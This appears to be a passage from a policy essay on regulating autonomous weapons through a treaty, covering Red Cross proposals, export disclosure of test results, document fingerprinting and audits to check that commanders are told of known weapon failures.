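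The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while and then give back. The bus may be a lawful target when the commander launches the weapon but protected by the time the weapon strikes. Under the restriction, users would not have to predict such changes. However, the valley weapon already targeted only tanks, so its user would still need to know what it mistakes for them.

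### What a treaty could add

A treaty could cover sales, which national directives mostly leave to contracts. It could require exporters to give buyers their test results, including those for the version being sold, and to pass on any failures that other customers report. Armenia and India both raised the transfer or diversion of autonomous weapons in September, and Armenia regretted that the revised draft didn't address it. They were concerned about weapons reaching the wrong hands, but a paragraph on transfers would be a natural place to require exporters to inform buyers.

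A treaty would also be harder to change than a directive that one government can revise in 90 days. Targeting law is currently unclear on whether knowledge a ministry has not shared counts against the state, and a treaty could settle this.

The CCW has precedents for practical rules of this kind. Its 1996 amended protocol on mines requires armed forces to issue instructions and train personnel for their duties. It also allows no more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines that a force scatters from a distance to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. A universal limit on recognition errors would make less sense, because an error rate of 2% can be tolerable on a road full of tanks but disastrous in a valley full of farms. But states could agree on a minimum list of facts that a user must receive before launch, much like the model card described earlier.

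Russia's objection that existing law is enough is partly persuasive, since a commander already has a duty to verify her targets. But that duty doesn't clearly oblige a supplier or a ministry to tell her anything in peacetime, when they write the manual. A better objection is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and some of the main military powers might not join. The treaty could still help buyers. A small state that had joined could tell every supplier that it could not legally accept a weapon without the list, and a supplier from a country outside the treaty might comply to make the sale.

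A weak treaty could also do harm. If it required only that a weapon "can be understood", it would be less strict than the American directive, which requires training in a system's capabilities and limitations. Governments that wanted to relax their own rules could then cite the treaty as the international standard.

### Checking that users have been told

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they can't tell from outside whether a commander knows how snow affects a weapon. However, a duty to inform operators of such problems leaves documents that an investigator can compare. If a test report from March lists a problem with tractors and a manual from June doesn't, somebody failed to pass the warning on. The investigator can establish this without seeing the source code.

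Utrecht University and its partner institute proposed that states keep operational logs detailed enough to review how a weapon functioned. Such logs would show, for example, that a weapon had dived on a tractor, but not what its commander had been told about how the weapon worked. States would therefore also have to keep dated copies of each test report, manual and update notice.

A state might rewrite a weapon's manual after an accident. To make such changes detectable, the state could deposit a digital fingerprint of each document with the UN when it issues the weapon. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals nothing practical about the contents, but investigators could later use it to check whether they had received the original manual. They couldn't use it to check whether the state had deposited a fingerprint for every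 report.

Auditors could also question a small random sample of commanders. If all 29 commanders in a sample could name the weapon's known failures, the auditors could be 95% confident that about 90% or more of the force's commanders could too. Few governments would let foreigners hold these interviews. National auditors with security clearance could hold them instead, and the state could publish the score without publishing the failures. Other countries would then have to trust those auditors.

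Buyers may be the best outside check on an exporter. They have the weapon, a strong interest in knowing where it fails, and sometimes the engineers to test it. Two buyers who compared the exporter's documentation might discover that it had warned only one of them about a failure. Exporters could forbid such comparisons in their contracts, so a treaty would have to protect buyers' right to make them.

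Stronger international checks look unlikely for now. In September, the chair revised the paragraph on investigating incidents and said it now contained only the essentials, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". In November, procedural disagreements stopped the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention's existing rules. Britain sees more promise in the voluntary exchange of review practices, which it thinks could build international confidence. An exchange could show that a state's reviewers ask about weather, but not whether the answer reached a particular commander.

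These checks can catch a missing entry, but not the omission of something nobody knew. If testers listed snow neither among the conditions they tried nor among those they left untested, an auditor can ask why before the weapon goes to a country where it snows.
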